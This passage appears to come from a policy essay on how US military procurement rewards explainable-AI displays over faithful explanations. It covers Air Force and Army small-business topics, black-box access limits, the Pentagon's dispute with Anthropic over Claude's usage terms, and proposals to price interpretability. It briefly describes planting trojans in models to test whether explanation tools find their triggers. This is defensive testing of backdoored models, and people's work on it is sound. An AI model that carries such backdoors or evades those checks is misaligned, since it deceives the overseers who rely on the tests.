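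The form of payment also affects a supplier's incentive to check faithfulness. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite work by Laffont and Tirole in which concern for quality helps explain cost-plus contracts, where the buyer reimburses the supplier's costs and adds a fee. Under a fixed price for a finished product, unlike a fixed wage, the supplier keeps whatever it doesn't spend, so it profits from spending fewer hours on those checks unless the buyer notices.

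### What the Pentagon asks small companies to build

The small-business research programs are the easiest part of military procurement to study, because agencies publish each request as a "topic" that describes a problem and what companies should deliver. Projects run in phases. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Latest Small Business Tech Contracts Include Airborne AI, VR Training*, Phase I tests whether an idea is feasible and is usually worth $50,000 to $250,000, Phase II is usually worth $750,000 over two years, and Phase III helps a company move its product into use. Topics are good evidence of what officials wanted but weaker evidence of what they accepted, since companies generally keep the rights to the data and software they produce.

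In April 2021 the Air Force offered up to $1.5 million per project for methods of explaining the decisions of autonomous systems. Its solicitation, published on HigherGov as *Explainable Decision-Making Pitch Day for Trusted AI*, shows that DARPA's explainable AI program had influenced buyers, since the Air Force cited the program as a sign of the field's progress. The Air Force described LIME, SHAP and the software library Captum as "proven useful", but mostly for classification. It wanted explanations for systems whose actions change what they observe next and whose goals take many steps to reach.

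The Air Force had thought about faithfulness. It named "explanation accuracy", one of four principles from NIST, and asked suppliers to measure how uncertain each explanation was. But it wanted the demonstration of the prototype to concentrate on six things:

- results against the objectives and measures in the company's feasibility study
- how the product could spread to many users
- a path into use that took account of users, engineers, lawyers, and contracting, finance and security staff
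- how it would work with other products
- how the company would support it
- which other government customers wanted it

Only the results could include a test of faithfulness, and each company set the measures for its results in its own feasibility study. It could propose a demanding causal test or a satisfaction questionnaire, and its customers, integration plans and support would count either way. To be eligible, companies also had to present their ideas at a pitch event in July, which favours explanations that judges can appreciate in a few minutes.

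Some suppliers closely followed the Air Force's description of the problem. A 2022 award abstract published by inknowvation mentions agents whose actions affect future states, reasoning about long-term objectives, and explanations that help people develop more effective algorithms. All three points appear in the Air Force's topic in much the same words, so the company was almost certainly responding to it. The company promises "a feasibility study" and validated "prototype concepts". We can't tell from the abstract whether the company changed its research to fit the topic or only changed how it described that research.

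AFWERX, the Air Force's innovation office, advertised over $18 million for small businesses through the pitch day and a related series of challenges. That would have paid for only about twelve projects at $1.5 million each, and the event covered trusted AI in general. But one award of that size could determine what a small company's engineers work on for a year and a half.

The Air Force's general rules create similar incentives to its pitch day. The Department of the Air Force's *24.1 Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) Direct to Phase II (D2P2)*, a set of instructions for bidders, lists a final report and regular status reports as the standard deliverables. Officials may add user manuals, engineering drawings, maintenance documents and, for projects that deliver hardware, a safety analysis. Bidders must describe their first planned product, its likely customers, the money needed to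 reach the market, their marketing expertise and their competitors. None of these requirements concerns whether a product's explanations are true, although officials can add one that does to a particular topic.

The instructions also say that fixed-price contracts are generally appropriate for Phase II. A company's payment for the current project therefore doesn't rise with its test scores, unlike in the example with 10 units of effort. The stronger incentive is the next contract, which depends on finding a customer. A customer who sees a demonstration can judge the display immediately but may never learn that an explanation was wrong.

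### Displays, monitors and a few exceptions

Several other requests and awards fit the pattern the model predicts. In 2025 the Army sought a tool to explain which features lead a network to detect an object, a task much like the truck example. According to Sweetspot's *Generalized Artificial Intelligence (AI) Explainability Tool for Object Detection* (2025), the tool had to be easy for people without AI expertise to use, and the first phase offered $250,000 for six months. A tool for many kinds of network can't depend much on the internal design of any one of them, which favours masking and surrogates over a careful study of one network's mechanisms. People without AI expertise are also the least likely to notice when a clear explanation is false.

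Sweetspot's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning (XRL) for Command and Control (C2)* summarises a 2024 topic whose product was a prototype for commanders. The aims included improving trust, safety and accountability, and addressing the "performance-explanation trade-off", which DARPA's managers had stopped treating as inherent by 2021.

The products are often separate from the model they explain. Charles River Analytics, which led one of DARPA's eleven teams, describes a $3 million Navy award for work that includes an "Explanation Interface" to display an AI's reasoning to a human teammate. Kitware's xaitk-saliency, an open-source toolkit for saliency maps introduced by Hu, Tunison and colleagues, is also separate from the model. Its developers define explainable AI algorithms in the documentation as "what we attach to the AI system to generate explanations". This suits a buyer who already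 owns a detector and doesn't want to replace it. It also means that the company selling the explanation may have had no part in designing or training the model.

Sometimes "explainable" describes a tool that warns users when a model may be unreliable, rather than one that gives reasons for the model's outputs. In June 2026, ResilienX won an Air Force award to monitor the health of machine learning models in drone systems. According to Unmanned Systems Technology (2026), a model can start producing unreliable results in unfamiliar conditions without any outward sign of failure.

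In December 2021 the Air Force made a request that doesn't fit the pattern. It sought explainable AI for radar and electronic warfare, and wanted statistics, obtained without expensive field trials, on how well and how reliably a network would perform in realistic conditions. HigherGov's *Explainable AI (XAI) for RF Applications of Deep Learning* calls for enough rigour to help declare a weapon system ready for use. An attractive display would not have satisfied this request. But the statistics describe the network's performance, not the accuracy of any explanation, so a company could meet the requirement with better simulations, without studying why the network made its decisions.

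A later topic on lasers and other directed-energy weapons, also listed by HigherGov, was further from the usual products. The Air Force wanted theoretical foundations for AI because neural networks are black boxes. The topic focused on neural collapse, a pattern in which a classifier's last-layer activations for each category gather around a single point late in training. Small-business money can therefore support research on the internal structure of networks when officials ask for it.

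First-phase awards leave little time for testing explanation methods. The Missile Defense Agency paid $149,823 for a six-month project by the company Cynnovative and Georgia Tech on making deep reinforcement learning more transparent, according to inknowvation's *X DRLSGT*. Federal Compass' *SBIR Phase I Proposal FX245-PCSO1-1242* records a $75,000 Air Force award to AI2 Incorporated, a Virginia contractor, for explainable AI in teams of people and machines. These sums are enough to adapt a known method and show that it runs, but they would rarely pay for the repeated experiments needed to find out when it misleads people.

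The records support a narrower claim than the economic model might suggest. Officials mentioned the accuracy of explanations, and some asked for rigorous evidence about the network. But neither of the Air Force's 2021 topics set a minimum standard of faithfulness, and their detailed requirements were about finished products and customers. Requests that use the word "explainable" are also an unrepresentative sample, since an agency that wanted to search a model for trojans might have called the work security.

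### What a customer can learn through an interface

Testing faithfulness is harder still when the customer doesn't receive the model's weights. A contractor that delivers a small truck detector can hand them over, but customers usually reach the largest language models through an interface, so they can use only black-box methods. They can ask the model for its reasons, for example, but the answer is another output that needs checking.

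With only black-box access, some simple questions also take many requests to answer. Suppose a model reads 20 intelligence reports and recommends a target, and an analyst wants to know which reports mattered. Removing one report at a time takes 20 more requests. Removing every pair takes another 190, and trying every combination takes over a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). With the weights, an engineer could calculate derivatives for all 20 reports in a single backward pass through the network. These would give only a rough estimate of each report's influence, but they would show which combinations were worth testing.

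A commercial interface can rule out even some black-box methods. The most successful tool in AuditBench had the model continue text outside its usual chat format, which the supplier may not allow. A small company that wants to sell explanation tools for these models has to design them around what the interface permits, so by setting the terms of access, the supplier also determines which methods other companies develop.

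In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each ceiling is more than twice the highest estimate of what DARPA's eleven explanation teams cost over four years. The Pentagon may spend less than these ceilings, and the contracts were for using AI in military work rather than studying it. But they show how much more bargaining power the Pentagon has as a customer than as a sponsor of research.

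The Pentagon soon used that power in a dispute over how it could use Claude. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. In early March Hegseth declared the use of Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

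Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two legal powers. In August a federal judge in California called one of the designations "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), published the next day, found no government response and no ruling.

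Anthropic lost its contract even though it had produced some of the best-known research on the internals of language models. Other suppliers would learn from the dispute to be flexible about how their models are used, rather than to invest in interpretability. The department could presumably bargain just as hard for white-box access, though companies might resist that more strongly because anyone who obtained a model's weights could copy the model.

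Universities face the same obstacle. DARPA hopes to bring them closer to the companies through AI Forge, which it describes as a forum of universities, government agencies and frontier companies that would combine academic expertise with the companies' "advanced capabilities". DARPA also promises an exchange of talent and ideas. This could give universities access to leading models, but DARPA's public offer doesn't commit any company to opening its weights or activations to researchers. DARPA also expects to limit key staff to US citizens and permanent residents, which would exclude many university researchers.

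Participants would share the results, preferably under a permissive open-source licence, so a good method could reach civilian researchers quickly. DARPA also tells companies that they can "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. Companies know their models best, so their advice would be valuable, but they would also be helping to choose the measures by which customers might later judge them. In the economic model, a supplier prefers measures on which it already does well.

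### Paying more for systems that people understand

Officials could change these incentives by counting interpretability when they compare bids. The 2025 memo from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) recommends that agencies prefer more interpretable systems for high-stakes uses and treat the lack of understanding of a system as part of its cost.

Suppose an opaque targeting system costs $10 million and a more interpretable one costs $11 million. Officials believe that an undetected fault would cost $40 million and that the opaque system has a 5% chance of one, so they add 0.05 × $40 million = $2 million to its price, for a total of $12 million. If the interpretable system has a 2% chance of such a fault, its total is $11.8 million and it wins the contract. If the chance is 3%, its total is $12.2 million and it loses. A difference of one percentage point can therefore decide the contract,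 and nobody can yet estimate such probabilities that precisely.

FAS accepts that the policy needs a defined ranking, and also that producing one is "currently challenging" and standard measures are "potentially premature". It says its research proposals are partly meant to make a ranking possible, and notes that Bau and other researchers have suggested a standards group at NIST. It also suggests that companies could disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release, though it doubts that disclosure alone would support a ranking.

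It is also unclear what officials would rank. FAS refers to a ranking of "interpretability efforts", which would reward companies for the work they do. But a company with a large interpretability team can still sell a model that nobody understands well, and selling a short list of readable rules requires no such team. To choose between two bids, the buyer needs to know how well people can predict and correct each system. Effort would be easier to rank, so ranking it might repeat the mistake of rewarding what officials can measure.

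A more modest version of the proposal wouldn't need a general ranking. An agency could require white-box access for an independent tester, or pay for a faithfulness test on the system it plans to buy. The tester could plant trojans in some copies of the truck detector and check whether the supplier's explanation tool identifies the triggers. The Army may be moving in this direction. In March 2026 it asked industry for help with poisoned training data and with ways to understand and explain a model, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army eyes artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning assurance* (2026). Treating these as one problem would give testers a known cause to check an explanation against.

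### Gaming the test, and the size of the military market

Critics could object that suppliers will learn to pass any early test of faithfulness without making their explanations more faithful. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave students answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating. Companies could similarly tune a tool to the kinds of trojan that testers usually plant. This objection is a good reason not to use a single score in a pricing formula, especially since the DAIS researchers found that common tests of saliency maps give conflicting results.

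The risk of gaming is a less persuasive reason to do without tests, because buyers already reward presentation. In the example with 10 units of effort, equal weights lead the company to spend 5 units on its faithfulness score. Even if half of that goes into gaming the test, 2.5 units still improve the explanations, about four times as much as under weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Testers can make gaming harder by changing their cases often and keeping them secret, as NIST did with the hidden models in TrojAI. The greater danger is that officials believe an inflated score and skip other checks. Buyers would be wiser to treat the result as a minimum requirement at first and keep paying for independent investigation.

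Military purchases may matter little to companies with far larger commercial markets. A company that earned $20 billion a year would get only 1% of its revenue from a contract that paid $200 million in one year, and would probably not redesign its main model for that customer. Commercial demand even affects research that the military pays for, since the Air Force asks small companies to show that they can sell their products elsewhere.

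The Pentagon can still affect which methods people develop without changing a company's main product. It could require access for testers, which costs far less than a redesign. It is also a major customer for radar analysis and target recognition, which have fewer civilian buyers to outweigh it. Its conditions can also reach beyond its own contracts. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the restrictions on Claude also cover defence contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. A requirement for faithfulness tests could spread through the same contractors, many of which also sell to civilian customers.
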